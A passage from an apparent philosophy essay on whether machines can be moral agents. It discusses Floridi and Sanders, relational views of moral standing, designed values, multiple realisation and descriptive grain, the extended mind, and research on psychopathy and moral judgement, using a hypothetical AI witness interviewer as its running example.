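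There is also a substantive disagreement about whether to leave mental states out of the definition. Floridi leaves them out because nobody has direct access to an agent's mental states. *Moral encounters of the artificial kind*, a thesis from Stellenbosch University, likewise argues that requiring inner states runs into the problem of other minds. But mental states can matter even if they are hard to detect. Jurors cannot observe whether a defendant meant to kill, yet intent is still part of what makes a killing murder. Behdadi and Munthe point out that we could keep the traditional concept of moral agency and still follow Johansson's rule of treating whatever behaves like a moral agent as if it were one. In *Artificial Moral Agency*, Gudmunsen (2023) argues that if real intentional states differ from states that only look like them from outside, moral agency plausibly requires the real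 ones.

Critics also say that the account gives up too much of the purpose of moral agency. Fabio Fossa, in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019), notes that an act can count as morally good or evil under this account regardless of who decides what good and evil are. Floridi himself leaves it to people to set the tolerance, so people, rather than the interview program, judge that witnesses should not suffer too much.

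Behdadi and Munthe raise the problem of blame. We normally think that a moral agent who does wrong may deserve blame. If artificial agents do wrong but never deserve blame, and their makers could not have predicted what they would do, there may be nobody to blame. Andreas Matthias drew attention to this "responsibility gap" in 2004. Floridi insists that engineers remain responsible for how they design artificial agents, but this closes the gap only where the engineers could have predicted what the agents would do.

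Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008), in *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, use the method of abstraction to argue against Floridi and Sanders. They argue that if a fixed table controls an agent, anyone viewing the agent at the designer's level can see that it is not a moral agent and that the designer bears full responsibility. Brey (2014) proposes a "structural ethics" as an alternative to calling artefacts moral agents, so that one can study how software contributes to good or bad outcomes without treating it as an agent.

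If Floridi and Sanders are right, moral agency can obviously be realised in many kinds of things, since matchboxes, programs, companies and people can all meet their criteria. But meeting the criteria does not show whether any of these things can recognise distress as a reason. The question of realisation is open again when we ask who is responsible, because Floridi's own account of responsibility requires intentional states.

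### Moral standing in social practice

The philosophers Mark Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel also doubt that we can decide who belongs to the moral community by looking for mental states, but they do not look for simpler properties instead. On their relational view, moral standing arises in the interactions between people and machines. Gunkel, who is mainly concerned with the moral status of machines, argues that we respond to others as moral beings before we know what goes on inside them.

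Coeckelbergh took a similar approach to moral agency in 2010. He argued that a robot that only followed rules would be like a psychopath, because it would lack emotions, but that future robots might learn to appear to have them. He thought this less troubling than it sounds, since humans also rely on appearances when they judge one another.

Suppose the AI interviewer questions the witness for too long, and she angrily asks it why. It explains itself, apologises and is more careful with her the next day. On the relational view, exchanges like this are part of what makes the interviewer a moral agent. Nobody demands an apology from the glasses, even though they use the same program to classify expressions. The relational view therefore doesn't need the theory of cognition that Ienca found missing to explain why we treat the two devices differently.

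A problem with this explanation is that practices can be mistaken. Courts in medieval Europe tried and executed pigs for killing children, and it seems wrong to say that the pigs were moral agents for as long as people treated them as such. The courts seem instead to have misunderstood what pigs can do. Defenders of the relational view can answer that people criticise and change their own practices. But a common criticism of such practices is that the accused could not have understood what it was doing, which is a claim about capacities.

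A company could also train a machine to apologise convincingly because customers like it. If the witness found out, she might feel that the apology had been worthless. So the participants in the practice may still want to know whether machines and people share a capacity. Otherwise, the relational view leaves only the practical question of what a machine must be able to do for such exchanges to work.

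Coeckelbergh has also suggested that we might hold a machine responsible because doing so serves a social purpose, whether or not it deserves blame. Behdadi and Munthe ask whether we should then hold infants responsible too, if that proved useful. They also doubt that we could hold a machine responsible without regarding it as a moral agent, since it would presumably show the features that normally lead us to regard someone that way.

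Behdadi and Munthe propose asking how far machines should take part in practices that normally presuppose moral agency, such as holding one another responsible, instead of asking what the conditions for moral agency are and whether machines can meet them. For the AI interviewer, this means asking who should answer to a witness who has been hurt, whether the AI may decide alone when to stop, and how working with it might change how human interviewers treat witnesses. Behdadi and Munthe think the answers depend on ethical considerations, including the value of a machine's task and the harm it might do. We might also extend responsibility gradually, as we do with children as they grow up.

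They recognise that this approach has a "demarcation problem". A rule that keeps all machines out of our practices may also exclude some people who should be in them, and loosening it to include those people may let in machines that should not be there. For example, requiring the capacity for guilt will exclude some human beings, but requiring only the ability to give a reason for an action will let in a language model.

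Behdadi and Munthe also recommend caution. They say that if it is important to get good results, it is better to mistakenly treat something as a moral agent than to exclude a real one. This seems less cautious if Véliz is right that treating algorithms as moral agents could help the people behind them escape blame.

Behdadi and Munthe's questions also probably can't be answered without the older ones about capacities. Whether the AI interviewer should decide alone depends on whether it will recognise distress in a witness unlike any it has met before. Whether anyone should blame it depends, at least for those who think blame has to be deserved, on whether it could act for a reason. Behdadi and Munthe allow arguments about capacities, but as considerations in an ethical decision. We would therefore still need to ask whether machines can have these capacities, although we could no longer decide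 what to do from the answer alone.

### Values that someone else installed

Many arguments against robot responsibility are based on a capacity that robots lack, and engineers reply that they will build it into the next generation. Hakli and Mäkelä (2016), in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, avoid this reply by supposing that robots already have consciousness, emotions and higher-order intentionality, which includes beliefs about their own beliefs. These robots also reflect critically on their values and adopt those they think are best supported by reasons. Hakli and Mäkelä argue that the robots might still not be responsible, because responsibility also depends on how an agent acquired its capacities and values.

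One argument for this view relies on a thought experiment by the philosopher Alfred Mele. Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day and loves it. Her colleague Beth is equally talented but has decided, after years of reflection, that other things matter more to her. Their dean wants Beth to be like Ann, so he secretly hires brainwashers, who remove Beth's competing values and give her Ann's. Beth now enjoys working all day, and on reflection she approves of her new life for the same reasons as Ann. Mele thinks that Ann is autonomous and Beth is not, although their minds are alike in every relevant way.

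Mele explains the difference through attitudes that an agent cannot shed. Beth cannot shed her new values if her psychology prevents her from deliberately creating conditions in which she could give them up. An attitude she cannot shed is compelled, and not authentically her own, unless she arranged the compulsion herself. Mele extends this to a being that a devil creates with unsheddable values. Those values are also compelled, even though the being had no earlier control over its mind for the devil to override.

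Hakli and Mäkelä think that robots are like this being. A robot can learn and may surprise its designers, but without an initial goal it will do nothing, not even learn. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, this goal is a reward function, which scores the system's results. Someone else chose the goal, and the robot cannot get rid of it. The robot is therefore not responsible for actions that stem from the goal. Hakli and Mäkelä repeated the argument in 2019, in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents*.

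The reward function example fits some machines better than others. Developers of language models often use a reward function only during training, so it is more like a teacher's marks than a desire of the model's own. But training also gives the model tendencies that its developers wanted and that it may be unable to change, and the argument could start from those tendencies instead.

A more serious objection is that human beings do not choose their first values either. Behdadi and Munthe quote the philosopher Thomas Powers, who compares a child's DNA to software and hardware and its upbringing to a set of instructions from outside. They conclude that if design disqualifies machines, something similar will disqualify us. Hakli and Mäkelä expect this objection. They accept that outside influences may fully determine a person's character, but say that the kind of influence matters. As an example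 of influence that leaves a person able to shed the values it gave him, they describe a soldier's son who adopts his tyrannical father's values and becomes a mercenary, but later rejects nearly all of them and works for peace.

However, people also have attitudes they cannot shed. Someone on hunger strike can resist her hunger but cannot decide to stop feeling it. Hakli and Mäkelä say that their argument does not require another agent to have caused the compulsion, so it does not matter that hunger came from evolution rather than an engineer. By their reasoning, a well-paid man who steals a sandwich because he is hungry would not be fully responsible for the theft. They could reply that hunger leaves him free to choose how to satisfy it, but an engineer could give a robot a goal that left it equally free to choose how to achieve it.

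The comparison with upbringing suggests a difference of degree. Most children hear from teachers and friends who disagree with their parents, and they can argue back. A child who grows up in a closed sect may be closer to Beth, and a machine that learned from many people and could revise what it had learned might be closer to the soldier's son.

### Whether anyone can design a moral agent

Gudmunsen agrees with Hakli and Mäkelä that an agent's history matters but rejects the claim that design always deprives an agent of the autonomy needed for responsibility. Gudmunsen's thesis defines design as intentionally creating or modifying physical material so that the resulting system has a function. Under this definition, evolution is not design because it has no intentions, but every artificial system is designed, even one that surprises its makers.

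The thesis then holds that an agent acts autonomously only if the causal source of its action is not something that another agent did. The causal source is the earlier factor most reliably connected with the action when circumstances vary. In Beth's case it is presumably what the dean and his brainwashers did, because once they had decided that she should work all day, she would have ended up doing so in a wide range of circumstances. A woman with an ordinary upbringing would usually meet the condition, because what she does as an adult also depends on many things that her parents neither planned nor controlled.

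Most designed agents fail the test because their designers decide their character. Gudmunsen thinks a designer could avoid this by leaving the agent's character to chance or to evolution, and that evolution is the more promising method. Artificial life researchers let simulated organisms compete and reproduce with small variations. If a concern for others developed in this way, it would come from environmental pressures rather than an engineer's decision. Gudmunsen admits that the result might not quite be a moral agent but could still respond to some moral reasons.

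The proposal faces two objections. The engineer still chooses the environment, and if she chose it because it reliably produces cooperative organisms, her choice might be the causal source after all. If she did not, it is hard to see why values nobody chose should belong to the agent more than values somebody chose carefully. If an engineer copied an evolved agent exactly, the copy might count as designed and the original as autonomous, even though both would respond to the same reasons in the same way.

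Philosophers such as Harry Frankfurt avoid this result by denying that history matters. On views like his, responsibility depends on how an agent's motives fit together now, for instance on whether she wants to be moved by the desires that move her. Beth would then be responsible for her new way of life. Many people find this hard to accept, perhaps because they are thinking of the life that the brainwashers took from her. That reason would not apply to a machine that has had the same values from the start, since it has lost nothing.

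In another of Mele's examples, a goddess assembles a human zygote so that the person who grows from it will perform a certain act thirty years later. He grows up like anyone else, and it is hard to find anything in him that would make him less responsible than other people. Gudmunsen (2025) discusses such cases in *Designing responsible agents* and argues that designed agents can be responsible on every mainstream theory of responsibility.

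If Hakli and Mäkelä are right, it still makes sense to ask whether machines can have the same moral capacities as people, but the answer settles less about responsibility. A machine and a person could share every moral capacity, and only the person would be responsible. Inspecting the machine's parts would not reveal the difference, just as examining paper and ink alone may not distinguish a genuine banknote from a perfect forgery. Critics can reply that this view gives up the principle that we should judge people by what they understand and can control.

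History also matters for human-machine systems. This argument does not count against the man with the glasses, because the glasses give him information without changing his values. The motivation pump that Telakivi and colleagues imagine for Lisa is a harder case, since it changes what she is motivated to do. Mele's exception for compulsion that a person arranges herself would apply if Lisa had chosen the pump to help her act on her own moral decisions. If her employer had secretly installed it to make her work harder, she would be in much the same position as Beth.

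## How finely a capacity must be described before two systems can share it

A person and a machine can have the same capacity under one description and different capacities under another. A human interviewer and a machine interviewer may both stop when a witness is upset, but the human stops within a second, with her pulse racing, and the machine stops after a program has compared the witness's voice with thousands of recordings. Philosophers call the amount of detail in such a description its grain, so a coarse description has little detail and a fine one has a lot.

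Functionalists need a level of detail at which very different systems have the same states. Putnam found one by describing hunger and pain in broad terms. His critics object that he and his followers made multiple realisation look more common than it is by describing brains in more detail than minds.

### Uneven comparisons

*Multiple realizability revisited* (Bechtel and Mundale, 1999) gives the best-known form of the objection that comparisons between species can describe mental states coarsely but brain states finely. Someone might say that a human and an octopus share hunger because both look for food and stop when they have had enough, yet count any anatomical difference, however small, as showing that their brains differ. By that standard, two hungry people would also have different brain states, since no two brains are exactly alike. If we described hunger as finely as we describe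 brains, human and octopus hunger would differ too, for instance in what triggers it and how long it lasts. Bechtel and Mundale think that when both are described in equal detail, types of mental state match types of brain state across species.

Their evidence comes from how neuroscientists work. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, other critics of multiple realisation have similarly argued that scientists' use of the macaque's visual system to learn about human vision would make little sense if the two species saw by quite different means.

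Memory is also a less clear case of multiple realisation than it seemed. The philosopher John Bickle points out that fruit flies, sea slugs and mice all use the same chain of molecules to turn short-term memories into long-term ones. Experimenters have bred animals with a single protein in this chain altered, and these animals have normal short-term memory but cannot form long-term memories. So looking at brains more closely can reveal similarities as well as differences.

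Kim (2002), in *Testing Multiple Realizability*, replies that Bechtel and Mundale chose the wrong evidence. Related species inherit similar brain structures from a common ancestor, so we should expect these structures to do similar things in similar ways. The relevant cases are traits that evolved independently. Mark Couch examined one such case, the eyes of primates and octopuses, which Putnam had described as almost identical. Couch found differences in their pigments, their retinas and their ways of focusing light. But he also found that the eyes respond to different stimuli and at different speeds, so their jobs are only similar, and multiple realisation requires them to be the same.

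It is also unclear how to compare minds and brains at the same grain. *What is "the grain problem"?*, a post on the Brains blog, notes that we can describe a mental capacity more and more finely, first as vision, then as colour vision, then as colour vision that uses three types of receptor. Brains have no equally obvious series. Moving from whole brains to cells to molecules takes us to smaller parts, not to a more detailed description of the same thing.

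Bechtel and Mundale's warning is still useful for comparing people with machines. Someone who describes noticing distress in a single line, and then lists every difference between neurons and chips, will easily find multiple realisation. They will just as easily find that the person and the machine have nothing in common if they describe human noticing in rich detail and the machine only as "a program that outputs labels".

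### Which differences count

In 2000 the philosopher Lawrence Shapiro asked which differences between two things make them different realisers. A steel waiter's corkscrew and an aluminium one pull corks in the same way, so the difference in metal isn't relevant. A difference is relevant only if it affects how the thing does its job.

Shapiro thinks this leads to a dilemma about two things that seem to do the same job. If they share most of the properties that matter for doing it, they are not different realisers. If they share few of those properties, hardly any interesting generalisations will be true of both, and we have little reason to count them as one kind. All mousetraps can catch mice, but Shapiro calls generalisations like this "numbingly dull".

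The first possibility does not threaten the idea that machines could be moral agents. If the AI interviewer noticed distress in the same way a person does, the two would still share the capacity, although it would not be multiply realised. The second is more serious, because the two interviewers might have nothing in common except that they sometimes stop.

An example from the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn suggests an answer. A pedestrian in the United States sees a car accident, takes out his phone and presses 9 and then 1. We can predict that he will press 1 again because we know what he saw, what he knows about emergency numbers and what he intends. He could have learned the number in many ways, and a description of his nerves and muscles would not reveal what these ways have in common. The prediction is informative, and it could also be true of an AI agent. Similarly, we would expect an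 interviewer who recognises distress as a reason to stop to continue longer when the testimony is urgent and stop sooner when it can wait. If many such predictions hold for both interviewers, we have good reason to group them together.

Carl Gillett objects that Shapiro assumes without defence that a capacity and the properties that realise it belong to the same thing. On Gillett's alternative view, the capacity can belong to a whole and the properties that realise it to the parts. For example, an interviewer can notice distress even though none of her neurons does. Two systems might then share a capacity even though their parts have very different properties.

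Shapiro and the philosopher Thomas Polger later developed a more exact test. In the APA Blog's *On Multiple Realization*, they propose that things of type A and type B are different realisers of one kind if they meet four conditions:

1. One way of classifying things puts As and Bs in the same kind.
2. Another way of classifying things puts them in different kinds.
3. The features that separate them in the second classification are among those that bring them together in the first.
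4. The differences between them go beyond the variation we would expect within a single kind.

Digital and analogue watches meet the conditions because both keep time but do so by different mechanisms. Two analogue watches with minute hands of slightly different lengths fail the last condition. Polger and Shapiro think an hourglass and a digital watch fail the first because an hourglass is not enough like a watch. They conclude that some mental capacities are probably identical with brain processes, while others may be multiply realised.

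Polger and Shapiro (2023), in *The Puzzling Resilience of Multiple Realization*, ask why most philosophers remain so confident that minds are multiply realised. They suspect the reason is the idea that thinking is computation. But we can describe digestion as a function from undigested food to digested food, and stomachs are not computers. Many neuroscientists also use "computation" loosely, for whatever internal process explains cognition. The success of computational models therefore does not show that brains literally compute in Piccinini's medium-independent sense. Davenport's argument that morality cannot be restricted to human beings depends on the claim that they do.

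### Ferrets that see with auditory cortex

A well-known experiment on ferrets, published in 2000 by the neuroscientists Laurie von Melchner, Sarah Pallas and Mriganka Sur, seems to show the same capacity in two different parts of the brain. Surgeons redirected nerve fibres from the eyes of newborn ferrets towards the part of the brain that normally processes sound. Once the ferrets were adults, the researchers showed them lights in a part of the visual field that only the redirected fibres served. The ferrets responded as if they saw the lights, not as if they heard something. They could also tell patterns of thicker stripes from patterns of thinner ones, but the finest stripes they could make out were coarser than a normal visual pathway allows.

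If auditory cortex can process visual input as visual cortex does, vision seems to have two realisers even within one species. Shapiro disagreed, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. The rewired ferrets saw much less well than ordinary ferrets, so it is doubtful that they had the same capacity. Their auditory cortex had also developed some of the distinctive anatomy of visual cortex, which makes it doubtful that the realiser was relevantly different.

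The rewired ferrets' poor sight is weak evidence that they had a different capacity, since short-sighted people also see badly but still see. The ferrets had the capacity if it is responding to light as light. They lacked it if it is making out stripes of a certain width, but many people we would never call blind lack that too. The change in the auditory cortex is a better objection, because it suggests that tissue which takes over a job comes to resemble the tissue that usually does it. The two cases may therefore be closer to the steel and aluminium corkscrews than to the two kinds of watch.

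Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, generalises this idea, arguing that the more demanding a function is, the fewer things can perform it. Cao's example is a green brain. Although colour has nothing to do with how a brain works, there is probably no set of green materials with all the chemical properties a brain needs. If so, the laws of nature do not allow an exact working copy in green.

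Like Seth, Cao stresses that the processes that keep brain cells alive are closely linked to those that carry information, which makes a brain especially hard to copy. Speed also matters, because a reaction that comes too late often counts as a different reaction. For example, an interviewer who notices ten minutes later that a question was cruel has not done what the witness needed.

Cao also warns against confusing an output with the process that produced it. A chess program can announce its move by voice, on a screen or by moving a piece, and the form hardly matters because people can easily translate one into another. This does not show that the process that chose the move could run in any material. The words "Let's stop there" may sound the same from a person and a machine, even if the processes that produced them could not have been the same.

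Cao's doubts apply mainly to the full set of states in an ordinary mental life. Cao is agnostic or even optimistic about multiple realisation for narrow capacities under restricted conditions, partly because artificial neural networks have reproduced some of them well. Sorting photographs of faces into "calm" and "upset" seems narrow. Noticing that a particular witness has had enough is less narrow, because it may draw on almost anything an interviewer knows about people.

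### One capacity at three grains

We can describe what happens in the three interviews at a coarse, a middle or a fine grain.

| Description | Human interviewer | AI agent | Man with the glasses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse: signs of distress change what the interviewer does | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Middle: the interviewer represents the distress, weighs it against other reasons and recognises it in new situations | Passes | Could pass | Could pass, if what the glasses do is part of his noticing |
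| Fine: the process also has human timing, bodily arousal and human errors | Passes | Fails | Passes only for the weighing |

The coarse description is too easy to satisfy. A voice recorder that switched itself off whenever a voice began to shake would meet it, although the recorder treats nothing as a reason. A person and a machine that share only what the coarse description requires do not yet share a moral capacity.

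The recorder fails at the middle grain because it has nothing to weigh the distress against. The AI agent would pass if a change in either the witness's distress or the importance of her testimony could change its decision. It would also have to recognise a frightened witness who went quiet instead of crying. The man with the glasses weighs distress against testimony himself, but he depends on the software to recognise distress, so he might fail if it had learned only from crying faces.

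If the capacity is described in fine detail, the AI agent doesn't share it, because the agent has no pulse, reads faces at a different speed and makes different mistakes. A tired person may overlook fear, for example, while a program may mistake an unfamiliar accent for a faltering voice. Engineers could add human delays and errors, but it is hard to see how this would make the agent better at responding to reasons.

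This description also excludes some people. An interviewer who takes beta blockers for a heart condition may have a steady pulse however upset the witness is, and a blind interviewer who listens for distress will not make the usual mistakes in reading faces. Both can still treat distress as a reason, so the fine description fails as an account of the capacity even for humans.

If the AI agent passes at the middle grain, it and the human interviewer meet Polger and Shapiro's first condition, because a description at that grain puts both in one kind. They meet the second because a biologist or an engineer would put them in different kinds.

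The third condition is the difficult one. The difference between neurons and chips counts only if it affects how each system notices and weighs distress. If the program went through the same steps as the interviewer's brain, the difference in material would count no more than the difference between steel and aluminium. But she may recognise fear partly by feeling a little of it herself, while the program compares patterns of sound. In that case they do the same job by different means and meet the condition. They probably meet the fourth as well, because this difference is larger than those we usually find between human interviewers.

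The pair would then be a real case of multiple realisation. But this conclusion depends mostly on the assumption that the agent passes at the middle grain, and the other conditions cannot help to establish that assumption.

### Martians, notebooks and idle programs

In 2009 the philosopher Mark Sprevak argued that no grain gives functionalists everything they want. If they describe mental states coarsely enough to allow for minds very unlike ours, they also have to accept that human minds already extend into notebooks, libraries and computers. Drayson (2010), in *Extended cognition and the metaphysics of mind*, sets out the argument in detail. Its first part goes roughly as follows:

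1. A Martian could have a mind even if its body, its reaction times and the way its pains fade were different from ours.
2. Functionalists who accept this have to describe mental states coarsely enough to include the Martian's.
3. A Martian might store information as ink marks inside its head, and at this grain the marks would be beliefs.
4. According to the parity principle, it makes no difference whether such marks are inside or outside the head.
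5. The entries in Otto's notebook are therefore beliefs as well.

Clark and Chalmers would welcome this conclusion, but Sprevak thinks they must also accept a broader one. They had pointed out that Otto consults his notebook regularly, finds things in it easily and trusts what it says. Sprevak imagines Martians who each lack one of these features. One can use some of its mental resources only after a good night's sleep, which it rarely gets. Another quickly checks each memory for plausibility before accepting it. These Martians still have minds, so Sprevak concludes that none of the features is necessary. But if none is required, anything someone could look up in a library or on the internet would count as something she already believes.

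Sprevak's most extreme example is a computer program that calculates dates in the Mayan calendar 5,000 years into the future. The computer's owner has never run it and does not know it is there. A Martian might have the same procedure in its head, as an accidental by-product of its genes, and never use it. If that procedure is part of the Martian's mind, the program must be part of the owner's mind. Sprevak finds this absurd and takes it as a reason to reject functionalism.

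The problem would be worse for moral capacities. Suppose a man's phone came with a program that classifies facial expressions, and he has never opened it. If an unused program can be part of his mind, he might already have the capacity to notice distress in faces. Someone could then blame him for failing to use that capacity when he missed a witness's fear.

A finer description would exclude the phone. People who hear a list, for example, tend to remember the last items best, and Otto's notebook does not produce this effect. Critics of extended cognition have used such differences to argue that a notebook is not a memory. But an AI agent might not show the effect either, and we would hardly say that a Martian who lacked it had no memory. According to *Functionally Extended Cognition* (Milojević, 2013), if defenders of extended cognition define functional roles too finely, nothing outside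 the head plays them, and if they define them too coarsely, the result is absurd.

If Sprevak is right, the cases for machines and for human-machine systems either both succeed or both fail. A description of the capacity coarse enough to include the AI interviewer will also include the glasses, along with much that nobody wants to include. Excluding the idle program requires a description so fine that it also excludes the AI interviewer.

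### Ways to separate the cases

The idle program is the weakest part of Sprevak's argument. Michael Wheeler, whose reply Drayson reports, points out that functionalists can accept Martian minds without accepting that everything in a Martian's head is mental. Human brains also contain processes that only regulate breathing or digestion. Drayson adds that we would probably call the Martian's calendar procedure mental only if it worked closely with the rest of the Martian's mind. But then it would not play the same role as an unused program on a computer, so the parity principle would not apply.

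The same reply applies to the phone. A program that never affects what the man believes or decides plays no part in his weighing of anything, so it doesn't fit the middle-grained description, and it wouldn't fit even if it ran inside a Martian's head. The glasses are different because he acts on what they show him.

The middle grain also weakens the case that the AI agent and the man share the capacity, even though they use the same program to recognise distress. If nothing in the agent weighs the program's output against other reasons, the man could have the whole capacity and the agent only part of it.

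Shea (2018), in *Functionalist Interrelations Amongst Human Psychological States Inter Se, ditto for Martians*, would separate the cases in the opposite direction, allowing functionalists to accept Martian minds but deny that human beliefs often extend into notebooks. Shea distinguishes what makes something a psychological state from what makes it a belief. A human belief has its role partly because of its relations to human desires, perceptions and intentions. A Martian's states are also related to one another, but perhaps so differently that none of them is a belief. Notebook entries may lack the right relations to a person's other states to be human beliefs, and they have no relations to a Martian's states that would make them Martian psychological states.

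By this reasoning, an AI interviewer could have a mind of its own while the glasses remained outside the man's mind. But this is a serious problem for anyone who wants machines and people to share moral capacities. If the interviewer's states are defined only by their relations to one another, it might have a counterpart of the capacity to notice distress instead of the same capacity. Whether that counterpart is similar enough for moral agency would again depend on how finely the capacity must be described. Shea's reply is also weaker against the glasses than against the notebook, because the glasses' warning leads directly to the man's belief that the witness is upset, which combines with his wish not to hurt her and leads him to decide to stop.

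Wadham, in *Common-Sense Functionalism and the Extended Mind*, objects to how Clark and Sprevak use their Martian examples. They show that a mind can lack any one of several features and still have a mental state, then conclude that something lacking all of them can have it too. Wadham compares this to arguing that a drumstick is a pen. A drumstick cannot write, but neither can a pen that has run out of ink. It does not look like a pen, but some pens look odd. Both replies are correct, but the drumstick is still not a pen because it lacks too many of the usual features at once.

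The same objection applies to Semler's step from people who each lack one experience to a robot that lacks them all. But it does not show that the robot would lack moral capacities, since the missing features matter only if enough of them help define a capacity. Common-sense functionalists accept that the number needed may be vague. Wadham's objection therefore defeats one quick argument for machines and another for notebooks, and we still have to judge each case on all its features together.

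Another way to separate the cases is to distinguish where a capacity is from what it is made of. Vold (2017), in *Location, location, location*, argues that the extended mind thesis is only about location. Suppose surgeons moved part of the man's own brain into a box on his belt, with connections that worked as well as before. His noticing would then take place partly outside his body, although its material and organisation would be unchanged. Someone who thought only neurons could realise a mind could accept this.

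If Vold is right, a person's capacity could extend beyond the skull even if no machine could have a mind. But the glasses differ from brain tissue in both location and material, so anyone who claims that they are part of what realises the man's capacity must still show that silicon and software can play that role. Vold's distinction is therefore a better defence of extended cognition in general than of this example.

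### Whether moral theory can choose the grain

None of these replies shows which grain is right. Bechtel and Mundale originally complained, in part, that philosophers ignored scientists' purposes in classifying mental states and brain states. A doctor treating memory loss and an engineer building a search tool may sensibly describe memory at different grains. Elliott Sober similarly thinks no objective rule favors general explanations, which cover more cases, over detailed ones, which go deeper, or the reverse.

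The purpose of describing moral capacities is to say who can act for moral reasons and be responsible for what they do. A description that fits the voice recorder is too coarse for this purpose, because nothing in the recorder responds to reasons. Requiring a racing pulse would make the description too fine, because a steady pulse does not excuse an interviewer who ignores a sobbing witness. Semler's account of reasons-responsiveness is close to the right level of detail, and it is based on what responsibility seems to require, not on how brains or computers work.

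The choice of how finely to describe a capacity can be circular, because someone who already believes that machines can be moral agents may choose a level of detail that admits them, and an opponent may choose one that excludes them. One safeguard is to settle the description by looking at people first. We accept only some differences between people as excuses, and we can ask which capacities explain this before applying the answer to machines. The safeguard is imperfect because all the people we judge are alive and conscious and have human bodies. Comparing them can show that moral agency does not require a racing pulse, but it cannot show what would happen if all feeling were absent.

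Moral theories also disagree about what belongs in the description. Véliz would include feeling, and Semler would leave it out. This disagreement is separate from how detailed the description should be, because a description could require feeling without specifying pulse rates or reaction times, or specify every step of a process without including feeling.

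## Whether human moral capacities depend on feeling

Véliz thinks a moral agent must be able to feel pleasure and pain, but Semler disagrees. Philosophers on both sides have looked for evidence in people with weak or unusual emotions, including people with brain injuries. If such people can still recognise moral reasons and act on them, moral agency may require less feeling than it seems to. If they cannot, feeling may be necessary, but their inability could have other explanations.

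### Psychopathy and moral judgement

Psychopathy is a personality disorder associated with superficial charm, dishonesty, impulsiveness and a lack of empathy and guilt. Researchers often assess it with the Psychopathy Checklist, which has 20 items worth up to two points each. They usually count people as psychopaths if they score at least 25 or 30 out of 40. Sackris says in *The Disunity of Moral Judgment* that the psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley compared the disorder to colour blindness. One of Cleckley's patients could talk about goodness and evil and say that he understood, but neither could move him.

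In 1995 the psychologist James Blair tested whether psychopaths can tell moral rules from conventions. Most people can do this from an early age. Neil Levy explains in *Psychopaths and blame* that children as young as three accept talking in class if the teacher allows it, but say that hitting is wrong whatever the teacher says. Blair put similar questions to ten men with psychopathy in secure psychiatric hospitals. He expected them to treat moral rules as conventions, but they tended to say that breaking any rule was wrong, even with permission.

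Blair thought the men could not tell the two kinds of rule apart and said everything was wrong because they hoped for release. But they might have known the difference and wanted to seem very moral. The sample was also tiny, and Sackris points out that only six of the ten men failed the test.

Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl tried to remove the incentive to exaggerate in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?* (2012). They told 109 prisoners that half of the acts on a list would be wrong even if no rule forbade them, and asked which ones, so that calling everything wrong no longer helped. A prisoner's total psychopathy score did not predict his accuracy, but IQ and some parts of the psychopathy score did.

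Sackris overstates the evidence in writing that every attempt to replicate Blair's result has failed. One study Sackris lists tested 115 adolescent offenders. Those with high psychopathy scores distinguished moral from conventional wrongs as well as the others did under ordinary rules, but when the rules were different, they did so less clearly than those with medium scores.

A prisoner may sort acts correctly because he knows what other people condemn, even if he does not condemn it himself. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes a study that examined personal judgment and knowledge of social norms separately, by asking some American online workers whether they personally found an action acceptable and others whether society would. The results suggested that psychopathic traits are linked both to people's own standards and to their understanding of society's.

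*Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) combined 23 studies with 4,376 participants. In some studies, participants faced dilemmas about whether to sacrifice one person to save several. In others, they said which reasons mattered most in deciding, for example, whether a man may steal a drug to save his dying wife. The overall correlation between psychopathy and unusual answers was 0.14, so psychopathy scores accounted for only about 2 per cent of the variation in answers. The correlation was 0.18 in published studies and 0.03 in unpublished ones, so the overall figure may be too high.

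The unusual answers were also probably not all mistakes. Marshall and colleagues counted willingness to sacrifice one person to save several as a sign of atypical judgement, but many moral philosophers defend that choice. A convinced utilitarian with normal emotions could get the same score as someone who did not care about the victim.

Psychopathic traits may affect what people do more than what they think is right. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* reports this pattern in students who answered questions about moral dilemmas. In 2010, Maaike Cima and colleagues similarly found that psychopathic offenders judged dilemmas much as other offenders and healthy people did, and they suggested that psychopaths know right from wrong but do not care.

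Other results suggest that psychopaths do give less weight to harm. In *Disparities in the moral intuitions of criminal offenders*, Aharoni, Antonenko and Kiehl (2011) found that among 222 male offenders, those with higher psychopathy scores expressed less support for preventing harm and for fairness. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* argues that standard dilemmas miss part of the problem because they test abstract principles about physical harm. Psychopathic traits did affect answers to separate questions about frightening people. Those questions are closer to what an interviewer has to judge, since an interview may terrify a witness without injuring them.

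### Whether psychopaths lack empathy

These studies are relevant to the role of feeling only if psychopaths feel less for other people. Blair and his colleagues found some evidence of this in 1997, when they showed pictures to 18 psychopathic prisoners and measured changes in their skin's electrical conductivity, which rises with sweating. The men reacted less than other prisoners to crying faces, but just as much to threatening pictures such as a shark's open mouth.

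A large review by Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen and colleagues casts doubt on the general claim. The review covered 66 studies and 5,711 people, according to Palo Alto University's summary of it, *When Does a Man Become a Monster?* Some studies used questionnaires about empathy, and others asked people to recognise emotions, usually from faces or videos. Only 182 of the 1,672 reported results, or about 11 per cent, were statistically significant. Larsen and colleagues found little evidence that people with high checklist scores differ in their capacity for empathy.

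That conclusion may go too far, because a result that is not significant does not show that two groups are the same. If there were no differences, about 5 per cent of the results would be significant by chance, less than half the share the review found. On the other hand, the studies best able to detect a difference found one less often than the weaker studies did. An earlier meta-analysis, published by Amy Dawel and colleagues in 2012, did find that psychopaths were worse at recognising several emotions in faces and voices. Many of the questionnaires also rely on psychopaths to answer honestly, though habitual lying is one of the traits used to diagnose them.

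This uncertainty weakens arguments on both sides. If psychopaths have normal empathy, neither their cruelty nor their knowledge of right and wrong is evidence about whether moral agents need empathy.

### Injuries to the prefrontal cortex

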